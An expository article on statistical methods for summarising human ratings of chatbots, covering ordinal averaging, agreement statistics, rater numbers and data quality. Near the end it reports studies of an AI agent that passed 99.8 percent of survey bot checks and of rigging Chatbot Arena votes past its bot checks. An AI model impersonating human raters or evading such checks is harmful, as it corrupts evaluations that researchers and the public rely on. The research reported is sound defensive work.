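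B's ratings could have a similar explanation. Perhaps its four dissatisfied raters asked medical questions and the other 16 asked for help with writing. Readers would then learn much more from two listings, one for each kind of question, than from any figure based on all 20 ratings. But 20 ratings are too few for us to be confident that the chatbots' ratings cross in this way. When Schnuerch and colleagues repeated their analysis with a tenth of the Pew sample, still over a thousand ratings for each question, the evidence against simple dominance fell from overwhelming to about 8 to 1.

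### How averaging can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that an average can put the wrong system first even when a single rater perceives all the steps as equal. They borrow the idea of utility from economics and use it to mean how good the rater finds a text. The rater has a precise utility in mind, anywhere from 0 to 5, but the form accepts only whole numbers, so the rater rounds up.

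In a constructed case, systems X and Y each produce two answers.

| System | Utilities | Average utility | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| Y | 2.9 and 3.0 | 2.95 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |

The rater gets more utility from Y on average, but X's average rating is half a point higher. The utilities of X's answers are just above a whole number, so rounding up adds 0.9 to each. It adds 0.1 to one of Y's answers and nothing to the other. In general, the order reverses when rounding raises the worse system's average more than the better system's, by an amount larger than the true difference in average utility. Here that amount is 0.85 and the true difference is 0.35. Rounding up always adds less than a point, so a reversal can happen only when the systems' true averages are less than a point apart.

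Ethayarajh and Jurafsky round up because this divides the range from 0 to 5 into five equal bands, but rounding to the nearest whole number can cause reversals too. Answers worth 2.6 and 3.6 would score 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. Two answers worth 3.4 would both score 3, although their average worth is higher (3.4 rather than 3.1).

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. If a test includes many answers of widely varying quality, rounding adds about half a point to each system's average, so most of the error cancels when systems are compared. A reversal is more likely when a system's answers are all of similar quality, because they may all lie near the same edge of a band. Rival systems often differ by well under a point, so a reversal is possible in many of the comparisons publishers want to make.

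Ranking by average utility also assumes that raters want the highest average. Economists derive this rule from several conditions on people's preferences. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X when the same third option is mixed into both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give offensive text as a counterexample. If a company can't use any system that sometimes produces swear words, adding some to both X and Y makes both unusable, and the company no longer prefers either. Dangerous advice could make a chatbot unusable in the same way. For someone who would stop using B after one such answer, its twelve 5s don't make up for its four 1s, whatever value each rating is given.

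### Why a shared scale does not make raters comparable

A trust summary usually combines ratings from many people, who may use different parts of the same scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may rate every answer between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If they rate different chatbots, this difference in level distorts the comparison, though researchers can correct for strict and lenient raters. If everyone rates both chatbots, a constant difference in level cancels out, but a difference in how wide a range people use does not.

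Suppose three people rate X and Y from 1 to 5. Two of them only use 4 and 5, so 4 means "useless" to them and 5 means "excellent". Both give X a 4 and Y a 5. The third uses the whole scale and gives X a 5 and Y a 2 because they mildly dislike Y's tone. X averages 4.33 and Y averages 4.0, even though two of the three raters strongly prefer Y, because the third rater's wider range of scores has more influence on the average.

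Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on an earlier proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, which rules this out if, in addition to the usual conditions on preferences, all raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the value of each. A publisher can approximate this agreement by showing every rater a perfect answer and a worthless one for reference. That works in translation, where a correct version exists, and it would work for the physics problem. It would not work for a request for advice or a story, because good replies can differ so much that raters may not agree on the best one. Rescaling each person's scores to a common mean and spread does not fully solve the problem either, because two people's ratings can follow differently shaped distributions.

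### The story test

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose an alternative called system-level probabilistic assessment. Each rater reads several texts from two systems and then estimates the percent chance that one system is a better writer than the other. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the average differs from 50 percent. Raters decide for themselves how much a few terrible texts should count against many good ones.

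The researchers tested both methods on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowd workers each received five writing prompts, and for each prompt they read one story by each model and one by a person. Without being told which writer was human, the workers rated the stories on a five-point scale and also estimated the chances for pairs of writers. The researchers expected five results: each model would beat the next smaller one, people would beat ada, and people and davinci would come out about equal.

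| Comparison | Expected | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | Human better | 42.0% (10% level) | −0.822 (1% level) |
| babbage and ada | babbage better | 68.8% (1% level) | +0.644 (1% level) |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63.0% (1% level) | +0.322 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 57.5% (1% level) | +0.244 (not significant) |
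| human and davinci | Equal | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.389 (10% level) |

The brackets give the strictest level of statistical significance that each result reached. By the researchers' count, the new method recovered all five expected results and the average ratings only two, but this count depends on accepting significance at the 10 percent level. At the more usual 5 percent level, the new method would recover four, because it would miss the difference between ada and people. The average ratings would recover three, because they would no longer contradict the expected tie between people and davinci.

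The two differences between models that were not significant at the 10 percent level still went in the expected direction, so the average ratings put the four models in order of size. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that low statistical power does not explain the two nonsignificant results, because their tests would almost certainly detect the observed differences even at the 0.1 percent level. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since tests that powerful should have detected the differences at the 10 percent level.

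A more basic problem is that the right order is itself an assumption. The researchers assumed that larger models write better stories, which is plausible for GPT-3 but may not match what these 90 people liked. The expected tie between people and davinci has even weaker support. It rests on an earlier study in which readers could not tell davinci's text from human text, but readers can prefer one author's stories without being able to tell which author is human. The workers may have preferred davinci's stories, in which case the average ratings were right. The experiment shows that the two methods can lead to different conclusions, but it does not show conclusively which one to believe.

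The new method also limits what a trust summary can report. It measures how likely people are to prefer one system to another, but not by how much. Like pairwise choices, it does not establish whether either system is good.

### Are averages good enough?

Researchers have argued for decades about averaging ordinal scores, mostly without changing their habits. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) examined 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human–computer interaction. They counted 527 statistical tests of ordinal scores whose assumptions they could classify, and 319 of them assumed equal steps between scores. Of those 319, 154 were tests that researchers often choose because they want to avoid strong assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, assumes equal steps because it subtracts one paired rating from the other and then ranks the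 differences.

The usual defence is that tests based on averages are robust, meaning that they seldom lead to false conclusions even when the data break their assumptions. Statisticians have published simulations supporting this since the 1930s, but these answer only part of the objection. Williams explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that Stevens's rules come from concerns about measurement. A test can reliably detect that two averages differ without anyone knowing what the difference represents.

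Some of the most relevant evidence for robustness comes from *Five-Point Likert Items* (De Winter and Dodou, 2010), which compared the t test, which looks for a difference in means, with the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which uses only ranks. De Winter and Dodou invented 14 patterns of ratings, some balanced, some bunched at one end and some polarised, and drew 10,000 pairs of random samples for each of 98 combinations. The two tests' chances of detecting a difference were more than 10 percentage points apart for only a few combinations. When both samples came from the same pattern, neither test falsely detected a difference more than 8 percent of the time, against a target of 5 percent.

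One exception resembles the case of A and B. It compares a pattern in which 40 percent of ratings were 5s and 15 percent were 1s with one in which half were 3s and almost none were lower. Their means were close, at 3.70 and 3.54. With 200 ratings from each, the t test missed the difference in 71 percent of cases and the rank test in 9 percent. For A and B, a t test would not detect a difference however many ratings came in, provided the proportions stayed the same. With enough ratings, a rank test would show B ahead, because if someone draws one rating of each chatbot at random, B's is higher 52 percent of the time and A's 24 percent. But a rank test doesn't account for how far below a 3 a 1 is, so its result is no safer as a guide to which chatbot to trust.

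Liddell and Kruschke (2018) make the opposing case in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. In three psychology journals, every article they found that mentioned Likert and analysed ordinal data had treated the data as having equal steps. They showed that this can produce false alarms, hide real differences and reverse the order of two groups. For one pair of films, a t test on the star ratings favoured one film, while a model designed for ordinal data favoured the other. Averaging several ordinal items did not remove the errors, although researchers often defend averaging on proper Likert scales by arguing that several items together behave like an interval scale. Syiem and Velloso describe that question as still disputed, but they report wide agreement that equal-step methods are not justified for a single item, which is all that many trust summaries use.

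These findings are compatible because De Winter and Dodou tested for false alarms by drawing both samples from the same distribution. Their simulation therefore could not produce the errors that Liddell and Kruschke describe, which depend on groups that differ in spread or shape. Averages are fairly safe for comparing two chatbots whose ratings have similar distributions. They are least safe when one chatbot divides opinion or most ratings are near the top of the scale.

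More ratings do not solve this problem, since twenty thousand in the same proportions would still give both A and B a mean of 4.0. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises AI leaderboards for routinely averaging ordinal scores and describes the result as a modelling error that extra data can't fix.

### Ordinal regression

Liddell and Kruschke prefer a form of ordinal regression to the t test. The ordinal model assumes that each rater's trust varies continuously and that cutpoints divide its range into the levels on the form. A rater gives a 1 if their trust lies below the first cutpoint, a 2 if it lies between the first and second, and so on. A five-point scale has four cutpoints, which the model estimates from the ratings, so the levels can have any width.

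Syiem and Velloso explain the idea with a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10 percent of ratings are 1s, the first cutpoint is about −1.28, because 10 percent of the curve lies below that value. If another 15 percent are 2s, the second cutpoint is −0.67, which has 25 percent of the curve below it. A better chatbot moves the whole curve to the right while the cutpoints stay where they are. With F(x) as the share of the curve below x, τ as the cutpoints and b as the size of the shift,

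probability of score k = F(τ_k − b) − F(τ_(k−1) − b).

The second term is 0 for the lowest score, and the first term is 1 for the highest. Software estimates the cutpoints and the shift together.

For example, Syiem and Velloso reanalysed an experiment in which 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality and then rated how useful the training had been. The cutpoints were −2.59, −1.88, −1.14 and −0.25, so the bands for scores of 2, 3 and 4 were somewhat uneven, with widths of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.90. The model placed people who had watched a minimally similar avatar do the task 0.49 standard deviations below those who had practised it themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. It predicts that about 60 percent of those who practised would give a 5, compared with about 40 percent of those who watched the avatar. The actual shares were 62 and 35 percent.

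The same reanalysis found two significant effects on workload ratings, one on physical demand and one on stress, that the original study's equal-step tests had missed. This is weaker support than it seems, because the reanalysis compared three forms of training with active practice on each of the questionnaire's nine parts. At the 5 percent level, one or two of those 27 comparisons would be significant by chance alone.

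Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, give a better reason to use ordinal models. They took typical amounts of variation from real ratings of computer-generated text and simulated comparisons of two systems, with 3 or 10 raters per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. The ordinal model detected true differences more often than an equal-step model in every condition. With 50 texts it did about as well as the equal-step model with 100, which could halve the number of texts a test needs. Its advantage was largest when differences were small and ratings varied widely, both of which are common when people judge AI text. But they generated the simulated ratings from an ordinal model, which favoured the method that shared its assumptions, so the savings in real tests may well be smaller.

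The simplest form of ordinal regression also fits A and B poorly, because it makes one chatbot's curve a shifted copy of the other's. One chatbot then always dominates, so no shift can give B both more 5s and more 1s than A. A researcher can let B's curve be wider, which allows for more extreme ratings at both ends, but the fit is still imperfect. A's raters gave some 3s, so the band for 3 has some width, and a wide bell curve would put some of B's ratings in it even though B received no 3s.

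When the spread of trust varies between chatbots, the model's estimate of average trust can rank them differently from their average ratings. Two more constructed chatbots, D and E, have cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Trust in D has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and trust in E has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2. E has the higher average trust, but its average rating is 4.23, against 4.57 for D. Many of E's raters trust it far beyond the top cutpoint but can't give more than a 5, while those who distrust it can still give a 1 or a 2. Liddell and Kruschke warn about this kind of reversal.

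Yet it isn't obvious that readers should choose E. About 11 percent of its ratings are 1s or 2s, while D has practically none. E comes out ahead only because the model's bell curve extends to levels of trust too high for raters to express on the form. If the true distribution has a shorter upper tail, E's lead could disappear. A cautious reader would do better to follow the average and choose D, even though the average is misleading.

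Ordinal regression is therefore most useful for testing whether two chatbots differ. It is less suitable for the label, since few readers know how to interpret "0.49 standard deviations lower". Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting such models with free software, so difficulty is no longer a strong reason to avoid them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which is about deciding when an AI evaluation has collected enough data, reports its ordinal results more readably, as a typical performance level with a range that shows the uncertainty. For B, a single typical level would leave out the 1s, just as the median does. A publisher can avoid this by converting the model's results into a listing of the expected share of ratings at each level.

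### Figures based on few ratings

All of these summaries are less certain when there are few ratings. *Simulated data of movie ratings* gives the example of two films that both average 4 stars, one from 2 ratings and the other from 100. The first film's two raters could easily be friends of the director or happen to like that kind of film. A list of chatbots sorted by average rating has the same weakness, because a new chatbot with a few perfect ratings goes to the top.

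One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each average towards a typical value and pulls hardest when there are few ratings. A common formula is

adjusted score = (C × m + sum of ratings) / (C + n),

where n is the number of ratings, m is a typical score, such as the average across all chatbots, and C sets the strength of the pull. The effect is the same as giving every chatbot C extra ratings of m before anyone has rated it.

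Suppose m is 3.5 and C is 10. A chatbot with five ratings of 5 gets (35 + 25) / 15 = 4.0. One with 200 ratings averaging 4.4 gets (35 + 880) / 210 = 4.36. The first chatbot led by 0.6 points before the adjustment and trails by 0.36 after it. The two films would get 3.58 and 3.95, so the one with 100 ratings is the safer choice.

The chatbot with five 5s stays ahead if C is below about 3.5 and falls behind if C is higher. A publisher can estimate C from past data by dividing the variance of individual ratings of the same chatbot by the variance of the chatbots' true averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, C is 1 / 0.09, or about 11. C is smaller when chatbots differ greatly from each other, because a few ratings are then better evidence of which chatbot is good.

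This kind of shrinkage still averages the scores, so it still assumes equal steps between levels. A and B both go from 4.0 to 3.83. *Knowing When to Stop* uses an ordinal version, a model that pools information across test items and treats the levels as ordered.

Publishers can summarize a share of positive ratings with the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the share that would be positive if many more people like the raters took part. The statistician Edwin Wilson described the method in 1927. The simplest way to calculate a margin of error fails when everyone agrees. With 5 positive ratings out of 5, it gives an estimate of 100 percent and a margin of zero, even though five ratings are too few to justify that certainty.

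Wilson's method starts from the possible true shares and keeps those that are compatible with the result. A true share p passes if the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The lowest p that passes is the lower bound. With q for the observed share and z for 1.96, the solution is

lower bound = (q + z²/(2n) − z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

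The lower bound is 0.57 for 5 positive ratings out of 5 and 0.74 for 160 out of 200. A list sorted by the lower bound therefore puts the chatbot with 80 percent positive ratings above the one with 100 percent.

The bound is useful for sorting but easy to misread as an estimate. A chatbot whose only rating is positive has a lower bound of 0.21, but that is no reason to think 79 percent of people would dislike it. Shrinkage treats such a chatbot as roughly average, while sorting by the lower bound puts it near the bottom. Sorting by the bound makes sense for a list that people will use to choose a source of medical advice, but it makes it hard for a good new chatbot to get noticed. Neither method corrects for who chooses to rate, and the Wilson bound is too high if the ratings are not independent, as when one person submits several.

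A and B each have 16 ratings of 4 or 5 out of 20, which gives a lower bound of 58 percent and an upper bound of 92 percent for the true share of such ratings. A publisher who worries about failures can apply the same method to the 1s. B has four 1s out of 20, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 8 to 42 percent. A has none, but its true share could still be as high as 16 percent.

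## Agreement between raters and the number of ratings needed

The number of ratings a publisher needs depends largely on how much raters agree. If everyone gave an answer the same score, one rating would be enough. But raters often disagree, and researchers measure the disagreement with several statistics, which can give very different figures for the same ratings.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Suppose two crowd workers don't read the answers, and each gives a 5 nine times out of ten and a 4 otherwise. They will still agree on 82 percent of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

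Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. For the two careless workers, kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. Both versions suit ordered scores poorly because they treat a 4 against a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa solves this by counting large gaps more heavily than small ones.

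Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the data, whichever answers they belong to. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip answers, and researchers can choose how to measure the differences. The interval version squares the gap between two scores, which assumes the steps between scores are equal. The ordinal version uses the number of ratings that lie between the two scores, so it suits a single 1-to-5 item better.

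The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) assumes equal steps between rating levels. Its "consistency" version leaves out the variance between raters, so it ignores differences in strictness. If one rater always scores one level below another, their percentage agreement is 0 but their consistency ICC is 1. An ICC can also describe the reliability of either one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. The ICC for the average is usually much higher, so "ICC = 0.9" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it describes.

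In a constructed example, two raters score ten answers of varied quality. One gives 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the other gives 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. They match on six answers and are one level apart on four, so the average squared difference is 0.4. If we draw two of the 20 scores at random, the average squared difference is 3.56. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 3.56 = 0.89.

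Now suppose the same raters score ten good answers, each giving five 4s and five 5s. They again match on six answers and are one level apart on the other four.

| Statistic | Answers of varied quality | Answers scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Weighted kappa (squared gaps) | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
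| ICC for one rater, counting strictness | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The raters are equally close in both cases. Alpha falls because the good answers hardly differ, so the expected disagreement is only 0.53. Trust ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so they can have a low alpha even if the raters were careful.

### Similar answers and unclear questions

Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Agreement on ratings of AI answers is often much lower. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers compare pairs of answers to search queries. Some of the answers were written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to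 follow, and alpha averaged 0.19.

This was partly because some answers were too similar. For about a fifth of the pairs, the five workers produced no majority on most of the questions, and alpha there was −0.07. The researchers selected these pairs for their lack of a majority, so alpha was almost certain to be low. But when three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs as experts, their alpha was only 0.03. They called pairs equal more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid that option.

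Unclear questions can also lower agreement. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, ran two trials in which 18 crowd workers scored 40 replies to Twitter conversations, some by people and some by dialogue programs of the time. In the first trial, workers rated how specific each reply was to its context, and kappa was 0.12. The researchers suspected that workers found this idea hard to apply. In the second trial, they asked "How common is the response?", with a clearer explanation and more intuitive examples, and kappa rose to 0.31.

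The question, the explanation and the examples all changed together, so the trials can't show which of them helped. The two questions also don't measure quite the same thing, since an unusual reply may have nothing to do with the conversation. A publisher that raised agreement by changing its question could end up measuring something other than trust. Lowe and colleagues eventually kept only the question about overall quality, on which workers agreed much better.

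### Averaging over several raters

Even if individual raters are unreliable, their average can be dependable. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from differences between the answers. Averaging k ratings of each answer leaves those differences unchanged and divides the rest of the variation by k, as long as the raters' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is then

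k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. A single-rater reliability of 0.30 rises to 0.56 with three raters and 0.81 with ten, but reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters. The formula also explains why the twelve graduate students in Li and colleagues' experiment were so much more reliable as a group than individually.

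To find the number of raters for a target reliability R, we can turn the formula around:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R)).

With r = 0.30 and a target of 0.80, k is 9.3, so the publisher needs ten raters. Doubling r to 0.60 cuts this to three, so a clearer question can save a lot of money.

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If most raters find the same wrong answer convincing, adding more of them makes the average more reliable but leaves it misleading. The formula also overstates the benefit of adding raters if several of them copy their ratings from the same AI model.

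### Why rankings repeat when raters disagree

A publisher who only wants to compare chatbots may not need a reliable score for each answer, and so may not have to pay for ten raters per answer. In a constructed example, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and one chatbot is truly 0.3 points better than another. The better chatbot scores higher only about 58 percent of the time with a single rating of each, but more than 99 percent of the time when each score is the average of 200 independent ratings.

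Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, found this pattern with ten chatbots. Crowd workers chose the better of two replies to the same prompt, usually with three workers per pair and 200 prompts per test set. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.1 and 0.5, which the researchers called "seemingly unacceptably low". Yet BlenderBot and Microsoft's DialoGPT generally beat the other systems by statistically significant margins. The workers made pairwise choices, but the same reasoning applies to average scores.

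On one test set, a much simpler chatbot called ConvAI2 unexpectedly beat BlenderBot by 2 percent. The researchers reviewed the judgments and found 54 in which a worker had picked a clearly worse reply. All 54 came from seven of the roughly one thousand workers in the whole study, and those seven tended to disagree with the other workers. Scattered disagreement mostly cancels out in a large sample, but a few bad raters can still decide a close comparison if they supply a large share of the ratings.

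Professional raters disagree about single items too. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of raters with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Ranking of translation systems | English to German | English to Chinese |
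|---|---|---|
| On a single document, on average | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Over all documents that both raters marked | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese raters agreed less about single documents but more about which systems were better overall. A publisher therefore can't use agreement on single answers to predict how well a ranking will repeat. A direct test is better, such as splitting the raters randomly into two halves and comparing their rankings.

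### More answers or more raters per answer

Suppose a publisher can afford 1,000 ratings of a chatbot. It could collect one rating for each of 1,000 answers, or ten ratings for each of 100 answers. With N answers and K ratings of each,

variance of the average = V / N + E / (N × K),

where V is the variance in quality between answers and E is the variance between ratings of the same answer. The second term depends only on the total number of ratings, so it is the same for both plans. The first term gets smaller only if the publisher tests more answers.

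If the total variance is 1 and the single-rater reliability is 0.30, V is 0.3 and E is 0.7. The standard error of the average is then 0.03 with one rating per answer and 0.06 with ten. Rating more answers also covers a wider range of questions, which helps if the chatbot is good at some subjects and poor at others.

Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulation. They repeatedly drew small studies from their translation ratings and checked how often a second study preserved every significant difference found in the first. For a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per item and as many items as possible. They also strongly recommend having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, because a strict rater or a hard document then affects all systems alike.

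Google researchers seem to recommend the opposite. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their advice comes from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which simulated comparisons of two models. One model gave each response as often as human raters did, while the other had some random noise added. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell which model was closer to people.

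The simulations were based on real collections of ratings. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, the Toxicity collection contains social media comments, and D3code contains items that people in 21 countries judged for offensiveness. The table gives results for one level of noise.

| Collection | Matching the majority vote | Matching the full spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
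| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

One or two raters per item worked best when only the majority vote counted, but many raters per item were better when the measure compared the share of people who gave each response. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, got a similar result with numerical ratings. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few, and 100 per item could be a better use of a fixed budget.

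The two sets of recommendations serve different purposes. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system has the better average, while the Google simulations tested how closely a model reproduces people's views of each item. An average trust score is more like Riley and colleagues' translation ranking, so a publisher should usually spend its budget on having more answers rated, not on more ratings of each answer. But if it wants to say that one in five people distrust a particular medical answer, it needs many ratings of that answer, because with five raters that share is a single person.

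All of the Google results come from simulations. Pandita and colleagues did not confirm them with new ratings because their laboratory could not afford to collect them. Their simulator also treated every rating as independent, although most raters in real studies score many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real raters along with their ratings. In the Toxicity collection, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only certain budgets (250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), so the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold.

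The number of people matters as well as the number of ratings. If ten workers supply all 1,000 ratings, the average depends heavily on the tastes of those ten. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly proves that models that learn to predict preferences from a fixed set of raters retain some error, even if each rater rates an unlimited number of examples.

### Real differences between people

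Agreement statistics don't distinguish carelessness from differences of opinion. If half the raters give one answer a 5 and another a 2, and the other half do the reverse, alpha for the whole group is about 0, as it would be if everyone had clicked at random. But alpha within each half is 1. Both answers average 3.5, which doesn't match any rater's opinion of either answer.

Asking people to rate the same answers again can help separate real preferences from random clicks, because people tend to repeat a choice that reflects a real preference. Careful people are inconsistent too, though. In the earlier study of repeated comparisons, participants chose the same answer only 68 percent of the time. Another way is to check whether people with similar backgrounds agree with each other more than with everyone else.

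Researchers have built collections of ratings for this second kind of test. In DICES (2023), 123 people of varied backgrounds all rated the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from seeing different answers. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held their own conversations with 21 language models. Because participants chose what to talk about, a gap between two countries' ratings may reflect different questions as well as different standards. D3code (2024) has 4,309 raters from 21 countries, but the items they rated are not chatbot answers.

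Group comparisons need many raters. If the 123 people in DICES are divided into eight groups of about 15, two or three unusual people can shift a group's average. Scores may also differ because groups use the scale differently. For example, researchers have found higher acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, in some European countries. A publisher that finds a gap between groups should list their scores separately, but it can't assume that the groups disagree about the chatbot.

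Raters with different levels of expertise can also disagree. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) had four groups judge conversations with four chatbots of the time, including a later version of BlenderBot. The groups were 46 students who had talked to the chatbots themselves, 8 students who only read the conversations, 32 crowd workers and 3 chatbot developers. All of them judged the same eight qualities, by scoring conversations from 1 to 5 and by choosing between conversations.

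For overall quality on the 1-to-5 scale, alpha was 0.61 among the developers, 0.46 among the students who only read and 0.29 among the crowd workers. The developers' figure comes from just 25 conversations that two of them scored. Alpha between the developers and the crowd workers was 0.33.

Finch and colleagues then compared how large a gap each group saw between the chatbots, measured in standard deviations. Among the students and crowd workers, the gaps from the 1-to-5 scores seldom differed by more than 0.2, so these groups would have come to similar conclusions. Although the developers had some of the highest agreement with other groups on single conversations, their gaps often differed from the other groups' by more than 0.4, probably because they gave more extreme scores when they did disagree.

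Scores were more stable across groups than pairwise choices, which favours rating scales. The researchers advise against using developers to find out how ordinary people will see a chatbot. But these developers were experts in chatbots, not in the subjects of the conversations. If a doctor disagrees with the crowd about whether medical advice is correct, that is a reason to doubt the crowd.

### Inattentive workers and AI answers

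Researchers use several checks to catch careless workers. An attention check is a question with an obvious or prescribed reply, such as "Select 'disagree' for this item". Gienapp and colleagues also set a minimum time of ten minutes for a questionnaire with 15 pairs, and hired only people who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 99 percent. With these checks in place, their alpha was 0.19.

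They then estimated each worker's competence with a statistical model and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised the average alpha to 0.41. Some of that gain is automatic. The competence estimate depends mainly on how well a worker matches the others, so removing low scorers raises agreement whether they were careless or had different tastes. In a smaller test in which workers scored one answer at a time on four levels, alpha was only 0.21 after the same filtering.

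Agreement scores can fail to distinguish careful raters from careless ones. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science students who were keen to do the task well, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students compared language models' answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter that removed workers for low agreement might have excluded all four.

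A better check compares each worker's own scores for different chatbots. Ji and colleagues kept workers who rated a deliberately bad chatbot below the others, whether or not they agreed with other workers. This check can keep workers with unusual tastes while excluding anyone who gives every chatbot the same score.

These checks are not much use against a worker who has an AI model do the task. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys as a person would. It passed 99.8 percent of the quality checks, which included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. An agent like this could presumably also spot a garbled chatbot.

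That experiment showed that this can happen but did not measure how often it does. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of responses from 13 survey companies. Fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies contained text that was probably not human, compared with around 16 percent of 400 responses from the other company. The survey company Prolific developed the detection tool and paid for the study, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. AI may be harder to detect in ratings, because a worker who only clicks a number from 1 to 5 leaves no text to examine.

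People also produce much of the bad data that looks automated. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little or no English and wanted the payment. Some workers buy Amazon Mechanical Turk accounts through Facebook, so an account's approval rate is a poor guide to the person using it.

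### How much damage bad ratings do

Zhao and colleagues estimated how bad votes affect the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, assumed all were sincere, and replaced some with random votes. When 10 percent of the votes were random, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. Nobody knows what share of the site's real votes is careless.

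Dishonest votes distorted the ranking more than random ones. When 10 percent of the votes were cast to promote one model, that model rose at least four places in each of the three tests, and Mistral-7b-instruct went from 36th to 29th. To show that such an attack was feasible, the researchers wrote a program that could usually recognise a chosen model's answers. In October 2024 they also got automated votes past the site's bot checks, voting only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking.

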